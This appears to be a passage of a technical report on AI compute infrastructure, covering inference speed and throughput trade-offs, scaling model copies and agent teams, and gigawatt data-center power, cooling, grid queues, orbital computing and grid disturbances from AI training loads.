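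The last row uses the assumptions of Davies and colleagues, who take their delays from specialised low-latency chips. They conclude that faster memory brings little benefit unless exchanges take around one microsecond. On that basis, 128 chips could run Llama 3 405B at up to 776 tokens per second for one user.

Current systems are further from the memory limit. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) reports tests of GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters. Each token requires reading about 42 GB of weights at eight bits, so an eight-chip B200 server, with memory bandwidth of 64 TB per second, would allow about 1,500 tokens per second. The best conventional software reached 136 tokens per second at this precision, and a new program called TileRT reached 494.

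Most of the gap comes from latency. Conventional software launches thousands of small programs one after another, and starting and finishing each one takes time. TileRT combines them into a single program that keeps running on the chips. Engineers must adapt TileRT to each model, and it serves only one request at a time per server.

Other hardware can be faster. Nvidia reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, on Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX system with a context of 100,000 tokens. Groq chips keep weights in on-chip memory, and communication between chips is scheduled in advance.

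Software can also produce several tokens per pass. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one forward pass. It accepts or rejects each draft by a rule that leaves the probabilities of the final text unchanged. If it accepts each token with probability a, and the small model drafts k at a time, Erdil gives the average yield per pass as

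(1 − a^k) / (1 − a)

With an 80% acceptance rate and four drafts, each pass yields about three tokens. At the floor of 2.16 milliseconds per pass, that would allow nearly 1,400 tokens per second if drafting took no time. But drafting takes time, and in Erdil's model speculative decoding roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, from 35 to 71 tokens per second, at a similar cost per token.

### Speed per user against total throughput

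Serving one user at a time leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100. The chip can read the weights about 145 times per second, which gives one user about 145 tokens per second, but it has enough arithmetic capacity for around 10,000. Operators therefore process many users' requests in one batch, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every request.

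Erdil's formula for a single chip implies that an H100 working with 16-bit numbers can batch about 300 sequences before arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. Up to that point, extra users would add almost no time per token if each had only a short context. In practice, each token takes longer as the batch grows, because the chips have to exchange more data and read more cache.

Long contexts reduce the benefit further. Users share the weights, but each has a separate KV cache. For Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, the cache for a context of 100,000 tokens takes up 36 GB, which the chips must read for every new token. The weights take up 244 GB, so with more than about seven such users, the caches take longer to read than the weights. A larger batch then hardly reduces the cost per token.

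Mixture-of-experts models also need larger batches because one read of an expert's weights can serve several tokens only if they all use that expert. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 6 of 384 experts per layer for each token, plus one that is always active. If the router chose uniformly at random, a batch of 64 tokens would use about 63% of the experts in a layer, and a batch of 300 would use about 99%.

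SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports May 2026 measurements of this model. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and the system did not use speculative decoding. The throughput figures count both input and output tokens, and they include the chips used for prefill as well as those used for decode.

| Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second per GB300 chip | Cost per million tokens |
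|---|---|---|
| 73.4 | 139 | $5.31 |
| 36.8 | 1,920 | $0.38 |
| 25.9 | 6,812 | $0.11 |
| 13.1 | 11,056 | $0.07 |

Users at the top of the table get tokens 5.6 times as fast as those at the bottom, but each chip serving them does one eightieth as much work. Interactive services typically aim for 10 to 20 tokens per second, according to *Human-Less LLM Serving*, which is in the part of this range where each token costs less to produce.

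Software and workload both affect these numbers. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB200 NVL72*, which includes tests up to October 2026, uses recorded coding sessions as its workload. Each chip handled 65,387 tokens per second when each user received 100 tokens per second, but 3,017 when each user received 200. These totals look high because they appear to include input tokens, most of which the system read from its cache instead of processing again.

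Memory capacity affects throughput even when the model fits. GB300 and GB200 chips read memory equally fast, but GB300s have 50% more of it. In the May tests, the extra memory allowed larger batches, and at 27 tokens per second per user the GB300 rack had 2.8 times the throughput per chip of the GB200 rack.

The scale-up domain matters most for very large models. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* reports 11,814 tokens per second per chip on a GB300 rack at 107 tokens per second per user, compared with 70 on H200s. At four bits per weight, the model takes up 1.4 TB, more than an eight-chip H200 server can hold, so its experts would have to exchange data over the network between servers, which is 18 times slower than the links inside the rack.

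Comparisons between hardware generations also depend on the speed per user at which they are made. At 160 tokens per second per user, Nvidia measured up to 30 times as much throughput per megawatt on its new Vera Rubin rack as on GB300, using recorded coding sessions with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For the older DeepSeek-R1, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report that Vera Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of GB200. The larger ratio probably arises because GB300's throughput falls sharply near 160 tokens per second per user.

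### Adding copies

A service can grow far beyond the best size for one copy of the model because most requests do not depend on each other. Erdil notes that once a request has reached a copy, that copy does not need to communicate with the others. Twice as many copies can therefore answer twice as many requests, each at the same speed. If a chip fails, only the copy using it stops, and the service can rerun the lost requests on other copies.

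Measurements support this, though only on a small scale. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports 99% scaling efficiency from one GB300 rack to four on MLPerf, a standard industry benchmark. Nvidia used 288 chips to run DeepSeek-R1 at 2.7 million tokens per second.

The third row of the DeepSeek-V4-Pro table came from 60 chips, 28 for prefill and 32 for decode, which handled up to 3,072 requests at once. A site with 100,000 chips could hold 1,666 such groups and handle about five million requests at once. The groups don't need to be at the same site.

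A single copy, by contrast, would run slowly if chips 100 km apart shared every layer. Each of the 240 exchanges per token would take at least half a millisecond, the time light needs to travel that far through optical fibre, so the copy could generate no more than eight tokens per second. Splitting the layers between two sites, half at each, would add only about a millisecond per token for one round trip, but there is little reason to do this when the whole model fits in one rack.

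The copies still share a router, which assigns each request to one of them. The choice of copy matters most for long conversations, because the copy that answered the last message already holds the conversation's KV cache. In AgentX, SemiAnalysis' benchmark of coding sessions, the median request has 140,000 tokens of input, and the cache could ideally supply 99.2% of a typical request. A copy with the right cache would then process only about 1,100 new tokens instead of all 140,000. Nvidia's Dynamo software considers both the stored context and the current load when it chooses a copy.

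An operator can also move the cache. Erdil's figures are about 60 KB per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 360 KB for Mistral Large 2, so 140,000 tokens take up about 8 GB or 50 GB. The transfer takes about 0.1 to 0.5 seconds at 100 GB per second. It would take about 1 to 5 seconds over a link between sites with only 10 GB per second available.

Distance between the user and the server mainly delays the start of an answer. Reaching a server can take around 100 milliseconds, while chat services typically aim to show the first token within 0.5 to 2 seconds. The server sends later tokens without waiting for a reply from the user's device. Distance matters more for an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, if those tools run far away. At 100 milliseconds per call, 200 calls made one after another add 20 seconds.

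### Samples for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning creates a similar workload because the model writes many answers to learn from. The answers are independent, so developers can spread them over any number of copies of the model. No user is waiting, so the copies can use large, efficient batches.

The next weight update may have to wait for new answers, however. At 26 tokens per second (third row of the table), an answer of 10,000 tokens takes more than six minutes. If every update waited for new answers of that length, about 20,000 updates would fit into three months, far fewer than the 360,000 that the latency floor allows. At 73 tokens per second, the number would rise to 57,000, but each chip would handle only 2% as many tokens.

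The network has to carry new weights to the copies after each update. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the weights are about 800 GB at four bits each and take eight seconds to send at 100 GB per second. Each site needs to receive them only once and can then distribute them locally. Sending the samples back is easy because a 10,000-token answer is only tens of kilobytes of text.

### Teams of agents

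Agents use far more tokens than chat users do. Nvidia cites an analysis by OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many AI models, in which a single agentic request consumed 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat. Agents also pause while they run tools or hand work to other agents. At each pause, the operator has to keep the agent's cache in memory, move it to slower storage, or discard it and rebuild it later. Both the extra tokens and the pauses make each agent more expensive to run, but operators can still run a larger team of agents by adding more copies of the model.

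Messages between agents are too small to strain a network. If 1,000 agents each write 100 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token, together they produce 0.4 MB of text per second. By comparison, training Falcon-180B produced 360 GB of gradients per replica in every step.

Reading all these messages is a bigger problem. If n agents each send a report of m tokens to everyone else, the team reads n × (n − 1) × m tokens. With 1,000 agents and reports of 500 tokens, each agent reads about 500,000 tokens per round, and the team reads 500 million. If the agents are organised in groups of ten, each with a leader who summarises for the level above, a leader reads only 5,000 tokens. The summaries take time and lose detail, so the useful team size depends on how much the agents need to know about each other's work.

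Some work cannot be divided at all. If a fraction s of a task has to happen in sequence and n agents share the rest perfectly, the task gets faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 5% of a task has to be done sequentially, 100 agents finish it about 17 times as fast as one agent, and 1,000 agents just under 20 times as fast. Adding more agents can't raise the speedup above 20, even with a perfect network. Extra agents could still try other approaches or check the work.

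The speed of a single copy matters again for the sequential part. A 10-million-token chain of reasoning takes 28 hours at 100 tokens per second and less than six hours at 500, however many other copies are running. Shan and colleagues report that customers already pay extra for "fast modes", and that agents make up a growing share of the users willing to pay for very high speed.

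## Supplying gigawatts to one site

A site with 1 GW of IT power has to bring in that gigawatt plus the power for its cooling and electrical equipment. It turns almost all of this electricity into heat, which it then has to remove. Epoch AI normally assumes that total demand peaks at about 1.2 times IT power at sites of large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and at 1.4 times elsewhere. No stage between the power station and the cooling tower has a physical limit near 1 GW, but several involve years of waiting.

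### From power station to chip

How much generation a site can draw on depends mainly on the size of the regional grid. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood et al., 2026) compares a 10 GW campus, about ten times the size of today's largest, with peak demand in five US grid regions.

| Grid region | Peak demand (GW) | 10 GW as a share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| PJM (mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest) | 160.6 | 6% |
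| ERCOT (most of Texas) | 85.5 | 12% |
| CAISO (most of California) | 47.6 | 21% |
| NYISO (New York) | 31.9 | 31% |
| ISO-NE (New England) | 25.9 | 39% |

A 10 GW data center running day and night would use power equal to about 11% of average demand in PJM and 18% in Texas, which is more than its share of peak demand. A 1 GW site would need a tenth as much, a small addition to either grid.

The transmission lines that supply a site run at very high voltages because the power they carry is proportional to voltage times current, while the heat they produce grows with the square of the current. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the strongest US corridors have two circuits at 765 kilovolts and carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances. One such corridor could supply two sites that each draw 2.2 GW, including cooling. A campus with 10 GW of IT power would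 draw about 12 GW and need two corridors, or three if it had to keep running when one failed. This is a limit of the existing US network rather than of physics, since some high-voltage direct-current lines in other countries carry more than 10 GW. Bashir and colleagues add that a multi-gigawatt campus requires upgrades across much of the surrounding network.

At the substation, transformers lower the voltage in stages. Each transformer has a maximum rating, but a site can install more of them side by side, so the limit is how many the operator can get and how soon. Separately, rapid changes in the site's load put extra strain on this equipment.

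Inside the building, the difficulty is current. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *From Grid to Chip*, describe racks approaching 1 MW. Conventional racks distribute power at 48 volts, and at that voltage a 1 MW rack would need

1,000,000 watts / 48 volts = about 20,800 amps

which requires impractically thick copper bars. At 800 volts, the same rack needs 1,250 amps, and the loss in a given conductor falls by a factor of nearly 280. The industry is therefore moving to 800-volt direct current. The last conversion takes the voltage below one volt, where a chip using 1 kW draws more than 1,000 amps. Some manufacturers now put this converter directly underneath the chip to shorten the path.

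The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027. One rack could then draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. A limit on power per rack can restrict the size of the scale-up domain, because the fastest links between chips are short. It does not limit the total power of a site, because an operator can spread the chips over more racks.

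### Getting the heat out

To remove heat, a coolant has to flow at a rate of

mass per second = power / (heat capacity × temperature rise)

Cooling a 120 kW rack takes about 10 cubic metres of air or 2.9 litres of water per second if the coolant warms by 10 °C. Air cooling becomes impractical as racks get denser, and Song and colleagues describe how liquid cooling at the chip is replacing it. The liquid carries the heat to chillers and cooling towers, which release it outdoors. Cooling can use 10% to 20% of a site's power.

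For 1 GW, the water loops have to circulate about 24 cubic metres per second in total. The loops reuse this water, but cooling towers remove heat by evaporating some of their own water. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a site that shed a full gigawatt this way would lose around 36,000 cubic metres of water a day. Dry coolers avoid most of that loss but need more electricity on hot days.

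Larger sites can add more cooling equipment, so heat removal mostly raises costs and rules out some locations. Local authorities can also refuse to supply cooling water. Song and colleagues cite a utility near Detroit that suspended water service to one data center for 12 months in 2026.

### How many chips a gigawatt can run

OpenAI's largest systems use racks of 72 GB200 chips. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, puts the power of such a rack at 120 kW, which gives

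1 GW / 120 kW = 8,300 racks, or 600,000 chips

This leaves nothing for storage, network switches or other servers outside the racks. Epoch AI's example of a 10 GW training run has about 51,000 racks, or 196 kW per rack, but its 10 GW includes cooling. Its construction costs imply about 7.5 GW of IT power. That is 147 kW per rack, and

1 GW / 147 kW = 6,800 racks, or 490,000 chips

A gigawatt of IT power can therefore run roughly half a million GB200s, or about 720,000 of the older H100s. The H100 figure is scaled up from SpaceX's Colossus 1 site, which had the computing power of about 200,000 H100s and 278 MW of IT power in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. Newer chips usually draw more power each, so the number a gigawatt can run falls even as total computing power rises. If 72 newer chips drew 200 kW, for example, a gigawatt would run only 360,000 of them.

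### Queues for connections and equipment

The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Power often takes longer. Song and colleagues give 18 to 36 months as the typical time to build a data center and 5 to 10 years for the work on the grid. Their 2026 comparison of the time from planning to connection shows how much this depends on location:

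| Location | Years from planning to connection |
|---|---|
| Mumbai | 2 |
| Dallas | 2.5 |
| Atlanta | 5 |
| Virginia, London, Frankfurt | 7 |
| Amsterdam, Tokyo | 10 |

Grid operators in Alberta, Denmark and the Netherlands have paused new applications for grid connections. In Virginia, developers plan 37.5 GW of data centers on top of the 11.3 GW already operating. Some applications are speculative, and some developers apply in several places for one project. Several grid operators therefore now prioritize projects that are ready to build instead of processing applications in order of arrival.

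The two-year construction times are consistent with the seven-year waits because Epoch AI starts counting when work begins on the land, and a developer may already have secured power by then. Developers also choose places where they can get power quickly, so the largest sites are not typical of the whole queue.

Buyers of gas turbines also face long waits. Orders rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. By the end of June 2026, GE Vernova had a turbine backlog of 116 GW, up from 100 GW three months earlier, and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens had a backlog of almost 70 GW and lead times of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

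Average delivery times for large transformers and power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to IEA figures that Song and colleagues cite. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* says the supply of turbines and transformers tightened further over the past year.

These shortages come from limited factory capacity, which manufacturers are expanding. Siemens plans to make 50% more transformers by 2030. In *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026), Patel reports that GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are expanding turbine production and that Italy's Ansaldo Energia is returning to the US market. New factories take years to add much supply, so power may still limit how fast sites grow until around 2030.

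### Gas turbines on site

Developers who cannot wait for the grid can generate their own power. The first stage of Colossus ran partly on its own generators, and many US developers now plan on-site gas plants. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Only about a fifth of the US projects have started clearing land or building.

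A site without a grid connection needs its own reserve capacity to cover breakdowns, maintenance and changes in load. The IEA calculates that such a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. A site with 1 GW of IT power and a total demand of 1.2 GW would need between 1.6 and 2.0 GW of turbines or other gas generators, and a pipeline to supply them.

Given the turbine shortage, the IEA doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster than a grid connection for large data centers. For a single site, the wait depends on the developer's place in the turbine queue. Two gigawatts is only about 1% of the combined backlog of GE Vernova and Siemens, so a developer that reserved turbines early, or can buy someone else's reservation, could still get power sooner than the grid could supply it.

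Some grid operators now favour or require this approach. PJM plans a faster route for large customers that bring their own generation. Since December 2025, Ireland's grid operator has required new data centers of about 10 MW or more to have generation on site or nearby.

### The largest planned sites

Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking includes only sites where construction has begun and completion is reasonably likely. The last column shows how many GB200s each site could power, though some sites will not use Nvidia chips.

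| Site | Planned IT power (MW) | Completion | GB200 chips it could power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 2,263 | 2028 | 1.1–1.4 million |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,925 | 2028 | 0.9–1.2 million |
| Stargate New Mexico (OpenAI) | 1,750 | 2028 | 0.9–1.1 million |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 | 2028 | 0.8–1.0 million |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceX) | 1,531 | 2027 | 0.7–0.9 million |

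The record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. Developers' plans imply slower growth, from 1,037 MW in October 2026 to 2,263 MW in May 2028, or a doubling about every 17 months. Growth could still be faster than planned, because a site that opens in late 2028 might not have broken ground yet. The largest site would reach 10 GW in mid-2029 if the ten-month trend continued, or in 2031 at the slower rate.

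Plans for 5 to 10 GW at one site are much less definite. The developer Crusoe has said that the Wyoming data center it is building with the energy company Tallgrass will start at 1.8 GW and is designed to be expandable to 10 GW, but this does not mean it has secured that much power. John Ketchum, who runs the utility NextEra, said in 2024 that some locations could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work". Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to a few gigawatts and to connect several of them for projects above 10 GW.

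### Meta's claim about single locations

Li, Golden and colleagues wrote in *ScaleAcross Explorer* (May 2026) that power demands and grid constraints prevent single locations from supporting hundreds of thousands of synchronous GPUs. Most of the team works at Meta, which has more experience than almost anyone with training across buildings.

This was already out of date as a statement about power. Colossus 1 passed the equivalent of 200,000 H100s more than a year earlier. Stargate Abilene now has 824 MW of IT power, enough for 400,000 to 490,000 of the GB200s that OpenAI uses there. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 are larger.

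It is unknown whether any site has used that many chips for one synchronous job. The largest such job with published details is still Meta's test on about 98,000 chips. If nobody has run a larger job in one place, a lack of power is not the reason.

The claim is more plausible for the "millions of GPUs" that Meta says its next models will need. Two million GB200s would require 3.3 to 4.1 GW of IT power, well above any site in the table. The claim may also apply to Meta itself. In January 2026, its Prometheus site had 339 MW, enough for only 170,000 to 200,000 GB200s. Its Hyperion site should have room for four or five times as many, so even Meta's limit depends on the date.

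### Using less power at peak hours

A site can also get connected sooner if it agrees to reduce its load when the grid is busiest. Grid operators usually judge whether they have room for a new customer by the hours of highest demand in the year, so a line or power station can count as full even though it has spare capacity almost all the time.

Norris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the US grid could take on 76 GW of new load if the new customers cut their use for the equivalent of 0.25% of the year. Epoch AI, citing the study, describes this as throttling chips for 22 hours a year. The 76 GW is about 10% of US peak demand, or enough for more than 70 sites the size of New Carlisle.

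A three-month training run would lose only 1% of its time even if all 22 hours fell within it. If those hours came as eleven two-hour interruptions, a ten-minute restart after each would add less than two hours in total. Waiting another year for an unrestricted connection would delay the run far more. Interactive services are harder to interrupt. Song and colleagues cite an estimate that lost computing is worth less than a tenth as much per unit of electricity in pretraining as in on-demand services. A site could run its chips from batteries or move some requests elsewhere.

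Practical evidence is still limited. In one test described by Song and colleagues, software repeatedly reduced a cluster's load without harming its priority jobs, but the cluster drew only 130 kW, about as much as one modern rack. Rules are changing faster than evidence is accumulating. Texas already has agreements under which large customers accept cuts, and PJM is introducing a programme to connect large customers before grid upgrades are complete.

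This approach adds more to the total power a project can use than to the power available at a single site, because the 76 GW is spread across the country and local lines and transformers still limit how much one place can draw. Epoch AI looked for US gas plants with spare capacity and found at most about 800 MW at any one of them, a Maryland plant that generates only 2% of what it could in a year. Its 10 GW example needed 23 plants, so a developer would have to split the training run between sites.

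### Computing in orbit

Data center satellites would avoid the grid. Elon Musk predicted in October 2025 that space would be the cheapest place to generate AI computing power within two to three years, and in early 2026 SpaceX applied for permission to launch up to a million such satellites. In July 2026, van Berkel compared 1 GW in low orbit with 1 GW on the ground, treating each 100 kW satellite as equivalent to one rack.

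Power and cooling turn out to be manageable. Panels that convert 30% of sunlight produce about 400 watts per square metre, so 1 GW needs 2.5 square kilometres of them, and some orbits have sunlight all the time. Heat can only leave as radiation:

power = area × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × temperature⁴

with temperature in kelvin. At 370 K (97 °C), each square metre of surface radiates about 1,060 watts, and a 100 kW satellite needs 94 square metres, or a panel of 47 square metres that radiates from both sides. This is optimistic because the radiator has to be cooler than the chips it serves. At 330 K it would need nearly 60% more area, which is still feasible.

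Launch costs are harder to predict. Van Berkel uses Musk's figure of 100 kW per ton and an expected future price of $200 per kilogram, so 1 GW of satellites would weigh 10,000 tons and cost $2 billion to launch. But the paper's data for SpaceX's next communications satellite give only 50 kW per ton, which would double the cost. Electricity for a 1 GW site on the ground costs about $0.6 billion a year, or $3 billion over a satellite's five-year life. Launching the satellites would thus cost about as much as the electricity they save, or ten times as much at $2,000 per kilogram.

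The network is the main obstacle to training. Van Berkel imagines 8,000 satellites in a cube, each with laser links to its six nearest neighbours. If a plane divides the network in half, the links across it carry 10 terabytes per second in total, compared with 28,800 on the ground. The gradient exchange moves about 12 bytes per parameter. At the usual six operations per parameter and token, a batch of one million tokens allows 500,000 operations for every byte that crosses the middle:

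500,000 × 10¹³ bytes per second = 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

The same hardware on the ground would reach about 2 × 10²¹, so training in orbit would be 400 times slower, or about 1,800 times slower in a flat formation.

These ratios depend heavily on the batch size. Large runs might use 30 million tokens per batch or more, which would shrink the gap from a factor of 400 to about 13. A sparse model would widen it again, because it does fewer operations for each parameter it exchanges. Google has proposed laser links 100 times as fast as those in the calculation, which would remove most of the remaining gap. Engineers would still have to keep thousands of satellites in formation, steer up to 48,000 laser beams and work around hardware they cannot repair. Van Berkel thinks cost-effective training in orbit is not credible within two to three years and that even ten years is optimistic.

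Inference in orbit is much more promising than training, because one satellite could hold a whole copy of a model. Satellites could therefore add to a project's capacity for serving users or generating samples for reinforcement learning long before they could host a large training run. SpaceX said in a May 2026 filing with US regulators that the schedule for launching 100 GW a year depends on unproven technology and may be impossible to determine.

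## Sudden changes in a site's power use

A grid with enough power for a gigawatt site can still have problems if the site's demand changes too quickly. Generation has to match demand from second to second, but according to Nvidia, power plants can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise. The demand from large training jobs changes every few seconds. A fault on the grid can also make many data centers switch to backup power at once, which leaves the grid with too much generation.

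### Why the whole cluster swings together

In synchronous training, all chips compute at the same time and then all wait for the gradient exchange. Each chip draws near its maximum power while computing and can drop to near idle power while waiting. Because the chips in a single job change power together, their changes add up, whereas those of thousands of unrelated jobs would average out.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, includes a power trace from a large job on H100 chips. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or from once every five seconds to three times a second. Other jobs have cycles of tens of seconds. Checkpoints cause longer dips. According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), power drops steeply during a checkpoint and rises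 sharply tens of seconds later, while inference creates no similar pattern.

The depth of the dips varies. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) shows a measured load that moves between 50% and 100% of its rated power about once a second, and cites reports of swings between 10% and 100%.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper estimate of the power swing from H100s. It assumes each chip falls from 700 watts to 100. Because about a tenth of the power is lost on the way to the chip, the load on the grid changes by 667 watts per chip, or 66.7 MW for 100,000 chips. At a 1 GW site running one job, the swing could reach about 430 MW if chips used half of the IT power and their power use fell by the same proportion.

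### How a regular swing can build up

Grids have natural frequencies at which they oscillate after a disturbance. A regular push at one of these frequencies builds up a large oscillation, much as small, well-timed pushes do with a pendulum. Choukse and colleagues distinguish three ranges:

| Frequency | What oscillates |
|---|---|
| Below 1 Hz | Distant parts of the grid against each other |
| 1 to 2.5 Hz | Generators in the same plant or in neighbouring plants |
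| 7 to over 100 Hz | Sections of a turbine and generator on their common shaft |

Oscillations in the last range can weaken or break the shaft, while those in the first can travel a long way. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida produced a 200 MW oscillation at 0.25 Hz that was still 50 MW when it reached New England. It lasted 18 minutes and caused no serious disruption.

Chaudhary and colleagues model a cluster on a standard test grid in which two regions oscillate against each other at 0.6 Hz. The result depends on the damping ratio ζ, which describes how quickly an oscillation dies out. At resonance, the grid amplifies the push by

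1 / (2ζ)

or about 17 times for a lightly damped grid with ζ = 0.03. If 100,000 H100s calculate for 80% of each step, the main component of their 66.7 MW swing has an amplitude of 25 MW. About 64% of this acts on the oscillation between the regions, so the power flowing between them oscillates by

25 × 0.64 × 17 = about 270 MW

The grid's frequency then deviates by 75 millihertz (mHz), above the researchers' limit of 50 mHz. At most 66,900 chips could run at resonance within that limit, or 222,900 if damping were good (ζ = 0.10).

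The problem arises only at certain step times. For 100,000 chips on the lightly damped grid, these are 1.61 to 1.72 seconds and 3.27 to 3.40 seconds. Lengthening the step from 1.67 to 2.5 seconds cuts the deviation from 75 to 10 mHz. Developers can change the step time by changing the batch size or the number of portions, though training may become less efficient.

The grid covering the eastern United States has natural frequencies of 0.16 to 0.32 Hz, which match steps lasting 3.1 to 6.3 seconds. Chaudhary and colleagues expect limits there to be about three times tighter than on the test grid, but this assumes that both grids have the same inertia (energy stored in spinning generators). The safe number of chips rises in proportion to inertia, and the test grid serves only 6.1 GW of demand, so a real interconnection can probably take more chips than the test grid.

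Meta's 20-second steps repeat at 0.05 Hz, below this range. But sharp drops in power also contain weaker components at multiples of the basic frequency, so slow steps reduce the risk without removing it.

The best-documented oscillation from a data center had a frequency of about 14.7 Hz, and the utility Dominion traced it to a single campus in Northern Virginia. It made lights flicker and once lasted nearly two hours. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the controls of the site's power equipment interacting with a weak part of the grid. The paper's list of major disturbances includes no oscillation traced to the regular power swings of AI training, so the evidence that training could cause one comes mainly from measured loads and grid models.

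### When data centers leave the grid

Data centers protect their servers with an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which switches to batteries when the grid voltage drops. Diesel generators take over if necessary. The servers keep running, but the grid suddenly loses their demand. Power plants cannot cut their output immediately, so their generators speed up and the grid frequency rises. Voltage rises as well, because the lines carry less power.

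The frequency initially rises at a rate of

lost demand × normal frequency / (2 × H × generating capacity)

where H is the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning generators could supply their full rated power. If a grid with 30 GW of generators and an H of 4 seconds loses 2 GW of demand, its frequency starts rising by

2 × 60 / (2 × 4 × 30) = 0.5 Hz per second

Mughees and colleagues get 0.46 Hz per second in a detailed simulation. The same loss has less effect on a larger grid.

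The largest such event in the PJM grid region occurred in Northern Virginia at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026. A conductor came loose on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had caused overheating. The grid's protection worked correctly, but PJM reports that 2,970 MW of data center demand moved to backup power. Voltage rose, and another 1,099 MW followed. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) puts the net loss at about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of PJM's demand at the time. PJM reduced generation and brought its power balance back within required limits in nine minutes. It saw no significant effect on reliability.

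*Large Load Risk*, by Henry of Texas RE, gives roughly 3,000 MW for the same event, which is close to the first drop alone. Texas RE is responsible for grid reliability in Texas. The figures from PJM and Dominion are more detailed but preliminary. We can't use NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* to resolve the difference, because it covers an earlier event in 2024. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability standards for the continent's power grids.

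| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial fault | Failed lightning arrester on a 230 kV line | Loose conductor on a 230 kV line |
| Demand lost | 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Peak frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Return to the grid | Hours later for most of the demand | Within 30 minutes |

In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, explains why the 2024 loss was so large. After a fault, the grid automatically tries to reconnect the line in case the problem has gone away. In 2024 the problem remained, so voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Many data centers switch to backup power after three dips within a minute and stay on it until somebody reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 MW of demand disconnected at the third dip. Each system followed its settings, but nobody had coordinated the data centers' settings with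 the grid's.

Northern Virginia lost about another 1,500 MW of demand on 17 February 2025. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT counted 26 events between January 2023 and September 2025 in which computing sites, including cryptocurrency miners, cut their demand by more than 100 MW. Ireland has had at least three such events, the largest 321 MW, according to CIGRE USNC's *NGN Webinar* (2025). Any data center with sensitive backup settings can contribute to these losses, whether or not it trains AI.

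### The NERC alert and the rules that follow

On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, about computing loads. PJM's *Compliance Update* (2026) gives sudden load reductions and "significant oscillations" as the reasons. The alert contains seven "essential actions" for grid planners, owners and operators. The table follows the draft in NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026).

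| Who should act | Action |
|---|---|
| Grid planners | Collect data on each site's equipment, protection settings, rate of power changes and use |
| Grid planners | Study at least once a year how much more demand each area can take before it becomes unstable |
| Planning coordinators | Review a site's effects when it grows, changes its settings or switches to a different use |
| Transmission owners | Test sites as they connect, if possible at full load, at no load and with a 10% voltage change |
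| Planners and transmission owners | Prevent short faults from cutting off sites, and work with customers on staying connected |
| Transmission owners | Install devices that record how sites respond to disturbances |
| Grid operators | Set up direct communication with sites and give them instructions to prevent emergencies |

The draft does not oblige recipients to carry out these actions, although PJM says they "must implement" them. Recipients had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August, but they face no penalty for leaving the actions undone. Data center operators do not have to answer to NERC, but grid companies can make their requests a condition of connection.

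In July 2026, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit its first mandatory standards for computing loads by 31 December. They will cover connection requirements and data for grid models. PJM expects minimum requirements for ride-through (staying connected during voltage and frequency disturbances) to follow in 2027. Texas has had its own ride-through rule since 1 August 2026.

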